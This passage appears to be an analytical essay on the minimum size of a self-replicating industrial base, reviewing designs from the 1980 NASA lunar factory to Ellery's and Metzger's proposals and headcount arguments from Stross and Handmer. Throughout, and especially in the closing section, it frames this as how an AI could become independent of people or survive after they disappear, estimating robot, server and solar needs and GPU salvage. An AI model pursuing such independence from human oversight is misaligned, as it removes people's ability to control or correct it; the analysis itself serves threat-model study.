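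The team chose 100 tons as an "intermediate trial value" between these estimates, which seem to agree only weakly. The lower range covers factories that would depend on Earth for chips and other difficult parts, while the only figure for a fully closed system, 433 tons, is more than four times the team's value. That figure may be too high for the Moon, since the interstellar mission was harder. Frosch's figure adds little because he had taken part in the Woods Hole group that used 100 tons in its example. The team also assumed a replication time of one year, for similar reasons.

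### What the team left open

Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. Such estimates can vary widely, even within the same chapter. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, who designed the chapter's other lunar factory, assumed a solar plant with an output of tens of gigawatts, thousands of times more than the 100-ton seed would use. The two designs are not directly comparable, because the other factory was meant to produce goods on a large scale, but both were supposed to copy themselves from lunar soil.

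The team was also unsure who would run the factory. The design called for full autonomy, partly because this was the harder problem. In practice, the team thought people on Earth might operate the machines directly or supervise a computer that handled the routine work. People might also live at the factory and help it reproduce. A completely autonomous factory was possible in principle but might prove inefficient unless "a few human beings are present onsite to handle unforeseen problems." The team added that humans were the most compact general-purpose self-replicating systems known for certain. Any of these arrangements would have been a success for NASA, but an AI with no people left would need full autonomy.

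Software was the least developed part of the design. The mining robots needed vision and judgment beyond anything available in 1980. The team started from PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program with about 1,000 facts, and guessed that ten times as many would be enough to run an excavator. They estimated that a complete description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. But nobody has written that description, which would require designing every part.

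The team left open the minimum size of a "machine economy" but observed that the fully autonomous systems people had studied until then were "quite large."

### Automated industry on Earth

The team thought that if automation continued, an entire national industrial base might one day run with little human labor, which would make it in effect a self-replicating system. It called this "superautomation", a term it took from the engineer James Albus. It expected industry on Earth to become fully automatic "almost certainly" in the long term, but thought it "highly unlikely" that all human intervention would be removed in the near term, because some tasks would be harder to automate than expected, people might want to keep doing others, and companies would automate only as far as it was profitable.

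The automated factories of the time fit this forecast. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at Ingersoll-Rand in which six computer-controlled machine tools could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each shift, in place of about 30 operators with 30 machines. A factory planned in a Japanese government study would have a crew of 10 instead of about 750. Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. All of these needed far fewer workers than conventional factories, but still needed some, and none covered the mines or the mills.

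Automating industry in this way does not make it small. The team thought the main advantage of a purely mechanical factory was that it could run where there are no workers, and Earth has plenty of workers. Companies therefore have good reason to automate the plants they already own, and little reason to develop a compact seed that makes everything from ore. If this is right, ordinary business is unlikely to produce a 100-ton base on Earth, and a person or an AI would have to build one on purpose.

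Freitas and Gilbreath retell a story by the physicist Freeman Dyson about a commercial replicator. In it, a developing country could buy an "egg machine" that would grow within a few years into a complete set of basic industries, with transport and communications. The seller would guarantee it only if the buyer kept people out of the area while it grew. The team also listed more modest uses, such as solar arrays that would spread across the deserts of the American Southwest. They worried that a compact replicator loose on Earth might compete with people for space and energy, or bury them in its waste.

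The team's mass estimates are for the Moon, and it is not obvious how they would change on Earth. Hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen each make up only about 50 to 100 parts per million of lunar soil, so the factory needs a lot of equipment to collect and recycle them. On Earth these elements are in the air and water, and richer ores would allow smaller mining and chemical plants. But iron rusts on Earth, clouds block the sun, and a canopy on a flimsy web of wires would not survive a storm.

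## Later designs for small self-expanding industries

In 1992 two physicists, Klaus Lackner of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Christopher Wendt of the University of Wisconsin, began designing a self-copying industry for deserts on Earth. They wanted to slow global warming by turning carbon dioxide into rock. According to Thomas Bass's magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, they decided the machinery would cost too much to buy, so it would have to build copies of itself. They published their design in 1995. Most later designers planned industries for the Moon or the asteroids instead, and tried to start with much less than the 100 tons of the 1980 factory.

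### Auxons

Lackner and Wendt called their machines auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". Each auxon is a robot 10 to 30 centimeters across that does a single job. Some scrape up an inch of soil, some carry it to ovens, and others shape the metal and silicon into parts or assemble the parts. Freitas and Merkle describe an electrified grid of ceramic track, with about one robot for every 10 square meters and kilns 8 meters long that make new track. The colony also makes its own solar panels and doubles in three to six months.

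Freitas and Merkle's chart of replicators lists the auxons at about 20 kilograms with a replication time of four and a half months, and the 1980 factory at 100 tons and one year. This comparison is misleading because only a whole colony of auxons can copy itself. Bass describes a colony that starts at the size of a football field, about 5,400 square meters. That would hold about 540 robots, which would weigh 11 tons at 20 kilograms each. Covering half the field with ordinary solar panels, at 10 kilograms per square meter, would add 27 tons, and the track and kilns would add more. The seed would probably weigh tens of tons.

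Bass also writes that a colony doubling every six months could cover North America in ten years. But a colony that started at the size of a football field would cover only about 5,600 square kilometers after twenty doublings, roughly the area of Delaware. To cover the continent in ten years, it would have to double in less than four months.

The materials scheme is the most detailed part of the design. Ordinary soil contains about 5% iron, compared with perhaps 30% in a good mine, and much of its metal is bound to oxygen. Aluminum smelters dissolve the oxide in cryolite, a fluoride, but Lackner and Wendt avoided fluorides because they are scarce. They used silicon, carbon and hydrogen instead, in a ten-step cycle:

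- Hot silicon takes the oxygen from iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium, and becomes quartz.
- Carbon turns the quartz back into silicon and gives off carbon monoxide.
- Hydrogen turns the carbon monoxide into carbon and water.
- Electricity splits the water, which recovers the hydrogen.

Carbon also extracts the aluminum. After a first charge of silicon and carbon, the cycle needs no chemicals except those it recovers from soil and air. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminum with carbon, and gave up on it only because of the cost.

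Freitas and Merkle say Lackner and Wendt's design has a limited form of closure, because all its process chemicals come from the ten most common elements in the soil. Using only common elements also keeps the extraction ratio low. But Lackner and Wendt never listed the elements in the robots, furnaces or chip plant, and a few rare ones could raise the ratio enormously. Freitas and Merkle also note that the ovens would run at up to 2,300°C and hot hydrogen could leak and explode in air.

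The colony would have no central computer. Each robot would respond to its surroundings, and the colony could keep working if some were lost. People would occasionally reprogram the machines or fix bugs, and could shut down the solar panels by radio.

Lackner and Wendt looked for a basic principle that would make the system impossible and didn't find one. This is some evidence that the system is possible, but they did not design an actual robot, so they could not have discovered that a robot needed a part the colony couldn't make. Bass reports that they saw no conceptual difficulty in turning the refined materials into machine parts, including computer chips. That seems reasonable for rods and panels, but chips need much purer materials and much finer tools.

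### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, propose landing a seed set of machines that can't yet replicate itself. It builds a second set, which builds a third, and each generation can make more kinds of things than the one before. The team, from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, compares this to advancing from the machines of the 1700s to those of the 2000s within a few decades.

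The first set weighs 7.7 tons and uses 64 kilowatts. It consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a 2-ton power station. Turyshev recalculated this set's output assuming slower printers and less sunlight.

The early machines would be crude because the refinery could make only impure, weak alloys, which require thicker parts. Metzger and colleagues represent this with a "crudeness factor", the mass of a machine divided by the mass of its equivalent in the first set.

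| Generation | Crudeness factor | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | all from Earth | people, by remote control |
| 2 | 2.5 | complete units from Earth | people, by remote control |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | a few simple components made locally | people, by remote control |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90% local, chips from Earth | people, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 1.0 | 95% local | machines under close supervision |
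| 5 | 1.0 | 99% local, including chips | machines under loose supervision |
| 6 | 1.0 | 100% local | nearly autonomous |

Generation 2.5 adds new kinds of chemical processing to generation 2 and works alongside it. In most other cases in the model, new machines replace the old ones as soon as the new ones are ready.

The percentages for electronics are targets that the team put into the model, which doesn't test whether a lunar industry could meet them. The team does show why the industry would eventually have to meet them. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first set. At the same share, an industry of 40,000 tons would contain 2,000 tons of electronics, and the amount to launch would keep growing with the industry.

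The team reports two main outcomes after about 20 years. If the machines work as fast as they can, the industry needs 41 tons launched from Earth and grows to as much as 40,000 tons, with up to 100,000 humanoid robots. At half that rate, it needs only 12 tons from Earth and ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. The slower industry needs fewer imports because it stays small until it can make its own electronics.

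### Checking one generation

The eight printers make 4 kilograms of parts an hour between them. The refinery and the plastics plant supply 4.15 kilograms of material an hour, which is just enough. If there is sunlight 70% of the time, the output over a two-year generation is

4 kg × 17,532 hours × 0.7 ≈ 49 tons

A copy of the first set with a crudeness factor of 2.5 weighs about 19 tons, so the printers could make about two and a half copies, or 1.3 at half speed. The first step of the model therefore works at either rate, provided the robots can assemble everything in time.

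Copying the equipment in two years does not work with the printers of the time, which made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At the lower rate, eight printers would make less than 10 tons in two years, or about half of a crude copy. Metzger and colleagues accept that each generation might then take as long as ten years, during which machines would fail and their operators would have to be paid. They suggest printing molds and casting the parts in iron or aluminum, which they think could reach 1 kilogram an hour.

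Adding printers speeds up replication only to a point, because the industry has to copy the printers too. Even a set made almost entirely of printers could not replicate faster than a printer can print its own weight. For a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time, this takes about six months. Metzger and colleagues give three months, which better fits their 169-kilogram model.

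A larger discrepancy concerns the maximum output of a two-year generation, which the article gives as about 6 tons, with printers working at 0.4 kilograms an hour. Eight such printers would make 39 tons, while one would make about 5. If 6 tons were the limit for the whole set, it could not build even one crude copy of itself. The main results seem to assume the higher output, but the discrepancy makes the figures for later generations harder to trust.

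The results also depend heavily on other inputs. If sunlight is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If robots take three times as long to assemble a machine, the launch mass rises from 41 to about 83 tons, unless the industry takes another six to eight years.

### Why the slower industry settles near 100 tons

In the slower case, the mass of equipment stays near 100 tons for several generations. Metzger and colleagues chose half speed because it was the slowest rate at which the industry could survive and meet its goals. Each generation makes little more than its own replacement, and some of its output goes to other projects. The third generation has to build 80 tons of construction equipment, and the fourth sets aside 10 tons of metal for clean laboratories for making chips. Exponential growth starts only after the industry can make everything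 it needs.

Metzger and colleagues note that 100 tons is also the mass of the 1980 factory, and conclude that it is "the correct order of magnitude" for an industry just short of full closure. The match is weak confirmation, because the plateau depends on a production rate the team chose and on 80 tons of construction equipment it specified in advance. The team also had no parts lists for the later generations, which it extrapolated from the first set. If every mass and output rate in the model were ten times larger, the industry would grow at the same speed and level off near 1,000 tons. The 1980 estimate has the same weakness.

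At the plateau, the industry also still imports chips. In the slower case, only the final industry, at 156 tons, is fully closed. In the faster case, the industry had grown to 40,000 tons by the time it reached closure, but closure does not require that much mass. Metzger and colleagues add that the 1980 study did not attempt full closure. Freitas and Gilbreath did, however, attempt it for materials, parts and energy.

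In this model, Earth sends a total of 12 to 41 tons, which an AI on Earth could easily stockpile. The people would be harder to replace. Engineers supply the designs for every generation, and operators on Earth control the early robots despite a delay of about two and a half seconds. Turyshev calculates that if each robot needed half an hour of help once a day, 100 robots would take up 50 hours of operators' time a day. At that rate, the 60 robots of the small industry would need about four people working eight-hour shifts, and 100,000 robots would need more than 6,000.

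### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

Another way to shrink the seed is to replace chips with something easier to make. Gregory Chirikjian, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, studied this for NASA's advanced-concepts institute in 2003 and 2004. Freitas and Merkle describe his design as a package of 5 to 10 tons, with two robots, a small furnace, molds, mirrors and solar panels. Bulky but simple relays and vacuum tubes would control the robots instead of chips. Chirikjian's group built laboratory models of several subsystems and concluded that engineers could build such a system within 10 to 40 years.

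Chirikjian's 5 to 10 tons is the mass of a package that people on Earth would use to build the self-replicating factory by remote control. That factory would cover about a square kilometer. His figure is therefore comparable to the 7.7 tons of Metzger's first set, but not to the 100-ton figure from 1980.

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has proposed a complete lunar factory of about the same weight. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes a design of about 10 tons, or one medium-sized truck. He reasons that every robot or machine tool is an arrangement of motors, sensors and control electronics, so a factory that could print motors and make vacuum tubes could build any of them. He keeps the list of materials short and uses the same few processes for as many jobs as possible.

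Ellery estimates that this factory would copy itself in three to six months, and he considers six months conservative. Extracting aluminum takes about 350 megajoules per kilogram, so a 1-megawatt supply could provide the energy for 10 tons in 40 days. But printing may limit the speed more than energy does. To print 10 tons in three to six months, the factory would have to average 2.3 to 4.6 kilograms an hour, day and night. Metzger's eight printers would average 2.8, and they are several times faster than the printers available in 2013.

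The design was also incomplete. Ellery's group had tested motors with printed magnets or printed cores, but had not finished a fully printed one, and still did much of the assembly by hand. The factory would need salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. It would recycle the salt, and people could stop the factory from multiplying by sending no more.

In *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, a 2021 lecture for NASA, Ellery calculated that one such factory would become more than 1.5 million within 13 generations. This figure is 3¹³, which assumes that every factory makes two copies in each generation and none ever fails. If each made only one copy per generation, there would be about 8,000.

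Vacuum tubes may be good enough to control a digging robot, but they could not run a modern AI, whose chips each contain tens of billions of transistors. So an industry like Ellery's might be able to reproduce itself but not replace the hardware of the AI that depended on it.

### A probe the size of a suitcase

The lightest design from these years also has the least closure. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft of about 70 kilograms that would mine asteroids and print parts from a paste of metal powder and binder. Its body would be the size of a very large suitcase, with 18 square meters of solar panels. It could make about 47 kilograms of its own structure and machinery. The other 23 kilograms, including the chips, sensors, solar cells, lasers and wiring, would come from Earth, and the first probe would carry enough of these parts for a fixed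 number of copies.

According to Borgue and Hein, the probe could not be this small and also make all its own parts. Printers that can make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, and copying one would take a larger mine and better manufacturing equipment. They also thought the AI of 2020 could not manage a larger factory, and expected people on Earth to handle some of the navigation. They give no replication time. Leaving out the electronics makes sense for someone who only wants more probes, and they calculate that the design would save launch costs after about 17 copies.

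*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to a machine shop on Earth. The proposal starts with a 6,250-kilogram shop and shrinks it to a fifth of its length, width and height, which gives a 50-kilogram "Autofac" in one cubic meter. A robot would replace the machinist. A commenter objected that replacing the machinist was the hard part, because no AI in use could do ordinary jobs such as changing cutting inserts and clearing tangled metal shavings. The smaller shop would also still have to buy steel and electronics, as a normal shop does.

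### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not produced a smaller closed design. Ellery's 2025 article on alien probes, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, adds a new power source. He argues that a probe could use lunar materials to build a nuclear reactor like Magnox, an early British type. He still thinks the probe would need a capable AI to run it, and he doubts that language models are suited to the job because they do not learn by sensing and moving in the physical world.

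Turyshev's 2026 study includes a pilot plant that happens to have the same mass and output as the 1980 factory. He assumes that 100 tons of equipment, plus 23 tons for power and cooling, can make 100 tons of products a year. But the plant does not copy itself, and it imports 10 tons of materials a year and 5 tons of support supplies, as well as replacements for its power equipment. If it took three years to reach full output, it would cut deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tons to 419. Turyshev expects a settlement to import valves, seals, precision bearings and sensors at first.

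Some recent writers expect fast growth on Earth without proposing a seed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot costing about $100,000 could earn back its price in six months, so the number of robots could double in that time if the owners reinvested everything. This calculation assumes someone sells the robots and someone pays for their work. It may estimate well how fast an existing economy could add robots, but it doesn't give a minimum size for a seed.

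### What people still supplied

All of these figures assume help from people on Earth. The designers could leave out anything that a person there could send, repair or work out later, which is much of the reason the seeds are so light. Replacing that help might add almost no mass if it required only better software, or a great deal if it required a chip plant.

| Design | Mass | Replication time | Closure claimed | What people still supplied |
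|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tons | 1 year | full for materials, parts and energy, on paper | designs, software, perhaps supervision |
| Auxons, 1995 | about 20 kg per robot, probably tens of tons per colony | 3–6 months | full in intent, shown only for process chemicals | robot designs, reprogramming, bug fixes |
| Chirikjian, 2004 | 5–10 tons to start, full factory not given | not given | nearly full for the finished factory | remote control during construction |
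| Metzger and colleagues, 2013 | 7.7 tons to start, 12–41 tons launched in all | 2 years per generation | full by the sixth generation | designs, remote control, chips at first |
| Ellery, 2020 | about 10 tons | 3–6 months | nearly full | designs, salt |
| Borgue and Hein, 2020 | about 70 kg | not given | about 70% by mass | chips, solar cells, lasers, wiring, some navigation |
| Turyshev's pilot plant, 2026 | 123 tons | does not copy itself | partial | replacement equipment, some materials, support supplies |

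## The view that only something close to a whole modern economy would do

Nobody has built any of these seeds. The only industry known to make all its own machines is the world economy, which employs billions of people, and some writers think the minimum base would have to be nearly as large. In *How to Industrialize Mars*, a 2018 talk to the Mars Society, the physicist Casey Handmer dismisses self-replicating machines as a "diversionary tactic" and argues that a machine able to make everything industry needs would amount to "our modern globalized industrial society, in total."

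People who hold this view usually count workers rather than tons. Their figures give a rough idea of how much work robots would have to take over and how varied it is, but they don't measure the size of the minimum base.

### The last 1% at every site

Lee argues that for most jobs, buying a simpler machine that does 90% of the task and paying someone to set a box of parts next to it is cheaper than buying a humanoid robot. Lee expects firms to automate 95–99% of many jobs this way, hire people for the rest, and then expand the arrangement. If so, the number of robots could grow for a long time without making people unnecessary.

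The remaining work is also spread out, like the last 1% at Lee's mine in Chile, so the workers can't all live in one town. He expects the total to be large because a modern civilization has so many products, each with many inputs. He first guessed tens of millions, but later said it might be from millions to hundreds of millions.

Lee didn't say how many sites his 20 million people would staff. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so 20 million people could cover 4 million posts. If each of the 109 stages in Globaia's atlas had 1,000 sites with one post each, about 550,000 people could cover them all. Lee therefore seems to assume that AI needs most of the economy, or that a typical site needs many people.

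To explain why the last 1% would be expensive, Handmer describes a curve that relates the cost of a job to how much of it machines do. The cheapest point on the curve has moved toward more automation as technology has improved, but he thinks it never reaches full automation. He compares a cordless drill, which costs $26 but needs a person to line it up, with the Curiosity rover, which can drill on Mars without a person but cost $2 billion. The rover's drill has also been out of action for a year at a time. The comparison is unfair, since the rover is also a laboratory that had to survive a landing on another planet, but the difference in price is about eight orders of magnitude.

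Both arguments are about cost. They give good reason to expect that ordinary companies would keep some human workers, but they don't show that replacing those workers is impossible. An AI that wanted independence might pay to replace them even at a loss.

### Specialists and their machines

The wider case rests on the division of labor. Langlois and Robertson (1989), in *Explaining Vertical Integration*, describe a theory going back to Adam Smith in which firms in a small industry make most of their own inputs, and specialists take over as output grows. Early printing, for example, led to separate makers of paper, ink and type. Specialists do best where making a part efficiently means making more of it than any one customer can use.

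A small base would lose this advantage. An acid plant that normally serves hundreds of customers would stand idle most of the time if the base were its only one. A company would just waste money on the idle plant, but a self-reproducing industry would also have to build, maintain and copy it. A long list of processes can set a minimum size for the base even when demand is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that the base needs 1,000 kinds of plant, and the smallest workable version of each weighs 10 tons on average. The base then weighs at least 10,000 tons. Chip-making is an extreme case. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's remark that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips.

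The same problem arises with the machines that make machines. A lathe needs bearings, hardened cutting tools and an accurate lead screw, and the firms that make these use machines from other specialists. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro showed that this chain must end, but it could include most of industry before it does. People who think the base must be huge are in effect assuming that r, the number of new part types that each type adds in the parts-list formula, is close to one.

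Wear makes this harder. Handmer imagines a settlement of a thousand people like Cody Reeder, who demonstrates mining and chemical purification on YouTube. He thinks they could probably make anything, but not everything as fast as it broke. This is a failure of throughput closure, and fixing it would take more workers or better machines rather than more skill.

### How many people maintain present technology

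In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that it takes between 100 million and 1 billion people to maintain the current level of technology. The upper figure, which Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes, is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces Stross's case for the lower figure. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. A niche with 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, which implies careers of about 25 years, and it also needs trainers and an allowance for dropouts. The crew of an early 19th-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but no airline crew could do this for an airliner. Stross guesses that designing and building a space suit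 takes hundreds or even thousands of people. He concludes that colonizing Mars might be practical, but only by "plonking a hundred million people down there."

The economist John Quiggin, who posts as John Q, looked at trade instead. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (John Q, 2025), he points out that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the late 20th century, apart from some raw materials, and had fewer than a billion people until 1980. He also estimates that the population of the United States, the foreigners who supply its imports and the people who supply those foreigners add up to about 600 million. He puts the US population at 400 million, but it is about 340 million, which would reduce the total to 540 million.

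These calculations show that some large population is enough, but they can't show that a smaller one would fail. Quiggin presents his estimate as an upper bound. Stross meant his 100 million as a lower bound, but he reached it by listing specialties without adding them up.

Handmer went through the 27 most populous countries and marked those that could make nearly all of the most advanced machines, from computers to fighter jets. He concluded that doing so takes hundreds of millions of people. Cuba, with 11 million, has tried hard to be self-sufficient and failed. He says Australia is "not even close" to self-sufficiency, and he thinks Iceland would return to 18th-century living standards within a few years if imports stopped.

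The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion fully. Handmer counts South Korea, with 51 million people, as having a complete industry. Neither South Korea, which depends heavily on trade, nor Australia, which has had little reason to make everything itself, is a clear example. Cuba and North Korea are better tests because they had strong reasons to try to be self-sufficient. But Handmer's *How To Industrialize Mars* (2018), the book behind the talk, also describes fuel shortages in both countries, so their small populations may not be the main reason they failed.

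A small society might also forget how to do things. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, connects Stross's question to the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who argue that small, isolated populations can lose technology, but warns that their account seems to rely more on modeling than on direct evidence. Written records should reduce the risk for people, and it should be smaller still for an AI, because software that has learned a trade can be copied to any number of robots. Copying should also remove the need for much of Stross's training system. An AI would have to learn each niche once, which may be hard, but it would not have to replace 20 retiring experts every year.

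### Estimates for a settlement on Mars

The closest existing estimates of a minimum industrial base are for a self-sufficient Mars settlement, which would include humans. *Imagining Elon Musk's Million-Person Mars Colony* discusses Musk's figure of one million people for a colony that could survive the destruction of Earth. Handmer reports that Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society, expects industrial independence to take millions of people and many centuries.

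Handmer's figure is also about a million people, a hundredth of what he thinks current methods would require. Better processes and automation would have to make up the difference. He notes that complete automation would bring the number to zero, but calls that a von Neumann machine in disguise and "science fiction". So even he treats the necessary population as reducible by technology, although he doubts it can reach zero.

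In his talk, Handmer imagines giving Iceland one large containership of equipment and asking it to match the industrial versatility of Japan by 2050. The ship would carry as much as 2,000 flights of a SpaceX rocket, or about 300,000 tons at the 150 tons per flight he assumes in the book. That is 3,000 times the mass of the 1980 lunar seed. He calls the task almost, but not quite, unimaginable. The ship is a thought experiment, and he did not derive its cargo from a list of machines.

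Some estimates are far lower. Universe Today lists three papers, from 2001, 2003 and 2020, that put the minimum number of settlers at 500, 100 and 110. The figure of 110 comes from comparing the hours of work a settlement needs with the hours its people have. It assumes they can live without computers or robots, so it is little use for estimating the size of an industry that has to make both. Much of the gap between 110 settlers and 100 million comes from different assumptions about what they would have to produce.

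### A toaster from raw materials

Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, ran a small test of self-sufficiency in the late 2000s by trying to make an electric toaster from scratch. According to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, he took apart a £3.94 shop-bought toaster and found 404 parts made from at least 36 materials. In an interview for WRVO (2011), he estimated about 100 materials and said they were hard to count. His rules were that his toaster had to look and work like the original, and that he had to do everything himself, starting with the raw materials.

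To make a toaster, Thomas Thwaites collected ore from old mines around Britain and smelted iron in a microwave oven. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* reports that the project took nine months and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the original toaster. His project statement calls the result a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of the original. Thwaites told WRVO that it had been "the height of arrogance" to think he could do it alone.

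This is good evidence that one person can't replace an industry, even to make a cheap appliance, and even with a microwave oven that other people had made. It is weaker evidence about how large the industry must be, because Thwaites had no training in metallurgy and made only one toaster, so nearly all his effort went into learning and setting up. He also simplified the design a great deal. IFLScience reports that he reduced the materials to copper, steel, nickel, plastic and mica. The shop's toaster was cheaper and better made, but the basic design apparently didn't need most of its materials.

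### An economy built for cheapness and variety

The best reply to the whole argument is that the size of the present economy is not a lower bound on the size of a self-sufficient one. Companies choose materials and suppliers to make goods cheap, attractive and different from their competitors' goods, and they have no reason to minimize the number of processes in the world. Thwaites made a similar point in a statement in Make: magazine, contrasting the massive scale of industry with the "additional modicums of comfort at lower prices" it provides.

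A designer with a different goal could make different choices. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1956 article by Edward Moore on "artificial living plants", machines that would copy themselves from raw materials. Moore wanted the shortest possible list of materials and the simplest possible manufacturing processes. The 1980 NASA team followed the same principle in designing its lunar factory. An industry for machines could also leave out aviation, restaurants and most other things people make for one another.

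Stross anticipated part of this reply. In the passage that Equitable Growth reproduces, he denies that anyone can simplify a society that runs on just-in-time delivery and thousands of specialties. He says cars and phones have "invisibly accreted complexity" that makes them safer, cheaper and more luxurious, but much harder to engineer. This seems right about the society he had in mind, because he was asking how to maintain current technology. But an AI doesn't need luxurious cars, and if it could use a mining truck from 1930, its industry wouldn't have to reproduce the complexity added since then.

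### What Ford made and what he bought

Henry Ford came closer than anyone to putting a whole industry under one owner. *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025), a history from The Henry Ford museum in Dearborn, says he wanted total self-sufficiency in making cars. His company owned mines, forests, limestone quarries, and the freighters and railroad that served its River Rouge plant. The plant had its own coke ovens, blast furnaces, steel mill, glass plant, power plant and 30-acre foundry, and it employed 103,000 people in 1929. It had 93 buildings with more than 15 million square feet of floor space, according to the museum's *Ford Rouge Railroad*.

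Yarnell's *Hand-to-Mouth Inventory and the Model T* found that through 1916 Ford bought about half of the car's 5,000 parts from outside. Ford's Rouge complex eventually made virtually all of them, yet according to The Henry Ford, it never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers. Both can be true only if many of the suppliers sold materials, equipment or extra supplies of parts that Ford also made.

Freitas and Merkle's figure of nearly 100% closure looks too high. Contrary to their account, very little of the plant's rubber can have come from Ford's plantations in Brazil. Ford began them only in 1928, and the company gave up on them in 1945. Atlas Obscura reports that they produced 750 tons of latex against a goal of 38,000.

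Ford tried and failed to close the gap in rubber, but he seems to have had little reason to close most of the others. Langlois and Robertson explain that small parts firms were often cheaper, and that carmakers' move to yearly model changes favored outside suppliers. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A, much of the old machinery could not make the new parts, and production stopped for nine months. By the early 1930s his executives had decided that model changes would go more smoothly if many firms shared the work. Assembly adds that Ford found it harder to cut costs in the Depression than less integrated rivals did. A base that built one model of truck for 50 years and had no competitors would have none of these problems.

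Integration even helped Ford simplify some of its production. After he bought a company that made pressed-steel parts, his engineers adapted its stamping process to make crankcases, axles, housings and car bodies. Langlois and Robertson think separate suppliers would not have seen these opportunities. Ford's engineers also designed many of their own machine tools, and the company seems to have built some, because outside toolmakers did not understand what the tools were for.

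But the Rouge was efficient because it was enormous. It turned out as many as 4,000 vehicles a day, enough to keep a glass plant and a 30-acre foundry busy. A base that needed 100 trucks a year could not copy Ford's methods. It would need slower, more versatile tools, and the Rouge doesn't show how few of those would be enough.

### What simplification leaves in place

This reply is strongest against the headcounts, because they describe an economy that feeds, trains and entertains its workers and competes for their money, and a machine industry could drop most of that. The number of scattered sites is partly a matter of choice. A base that used fewer materials would need fewer mines, and one that extracted everything from ordinary soil, as Lackner and Wendt proposed, might need only one site, though it would have to dig far more. A base on Earth that used rich ores would still need robots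 at each mine and some way to move the ore.

The argument from minimum plant size is stronger, because physics and engineering, not only cost, limit how small a plant can be. A designer can shorten the list of plants, but each remaining one still has a minimum workable size. Handmer's point about breakage also holds. Simple machines may last longer or be easier to fix, but the base must still replace whatever wears out, and slow general-purpose tools make this harder.

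Simplification also works much better for some products than for others. Thwaites could use only five materials because a toaster only has to get hot. A crude truck can still carry ore, but a chip has to switch billions of tiny transistors reliably, so it needs much of its complexity to work. If the base has to run an AI as well as reproduce itself, the product that is hardest to make may determine how much of the modern economy the base has to keep.

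Finally, nobody has built the simpler industry yet. *Heterogenous v. homogenous manufacturing*, an essay on space colonies, argues that no existing technology can solve the "spare parts problem" for a colony cut off from Earth. That is probably too strong, since it rules out designs that nobody has tried. But an AI that lost its human workers tomorrow would have today's turbines, trucks and chip plants, which need the parts their makers designed for them. It would have to keep enough of that equipment running while it built something simpler.

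## The view that independence can begin before closure is complete

An AI on Earth would inherit power stations, warehouses of spare parts, scrap metal that people had already refined, and billions of chips, whereas the lunar factory would have to start from bare rock. On this view, the AI would at first need only enough robots to keep a useful part of this equipment running while they built the rest of the industry. Because the inherited stock would eventually run out, the AI would still need a complete industry of the same minimum size, but it would need it by then rather than on the day the people disappear.

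The outcome depends on a race between decay and growth. If a constant fraction of the inherited equipment fails each year and nobody replaces it, the number of units still working after t years is

N × e^(−λt)

where N is the number at the start and λ is the yearly failure rate. Meanwhile, the robots build more robots. If their number doubles every T years, the time they need to multiply K-fold is

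T × log₂ K

The AI survives if enough of its inherited equipment still works when the robots have become numerous enough, and capable enough, to make replacements.

### What the robots would have to keep running

The robots could abandon most of what they inherited, because a small workforce needs little power. A rough estimate can be made from figures in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. A humanoid robot uses about 1 kilowatt, and a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) uses about 12. On a central estimate of how much a human brain computes, one such server could run 30 robots. Ten thousand robots and the 330 or so servers they need would therefore draw about 14 megawatts, roughly eight times the nominal requirement of the 1980 lunar factory. A solar farm with batteries could supply that.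 But the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, and at the high end the robots and their servers would need about 400 megawatts.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the typical design life of solar panels at 25 years, so most panels would probably outlast the chips they powered. Robots would have to rewire many of them, because ordinary rooftop systems shut off when the grid goes down.

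Salvaging parts would keep more of the chips in use. Suppose that one GPU in 16 fails each year, and that a server becomes useless when any of its eight GPUs fails. If nobody swaps parts, only about 60% of the servers still work after a year. If robots move the good GPUs into fewer servers, they lose only the 6% of GPUs that failed, and the emptied servers provide spare fans, cables and power supplies.

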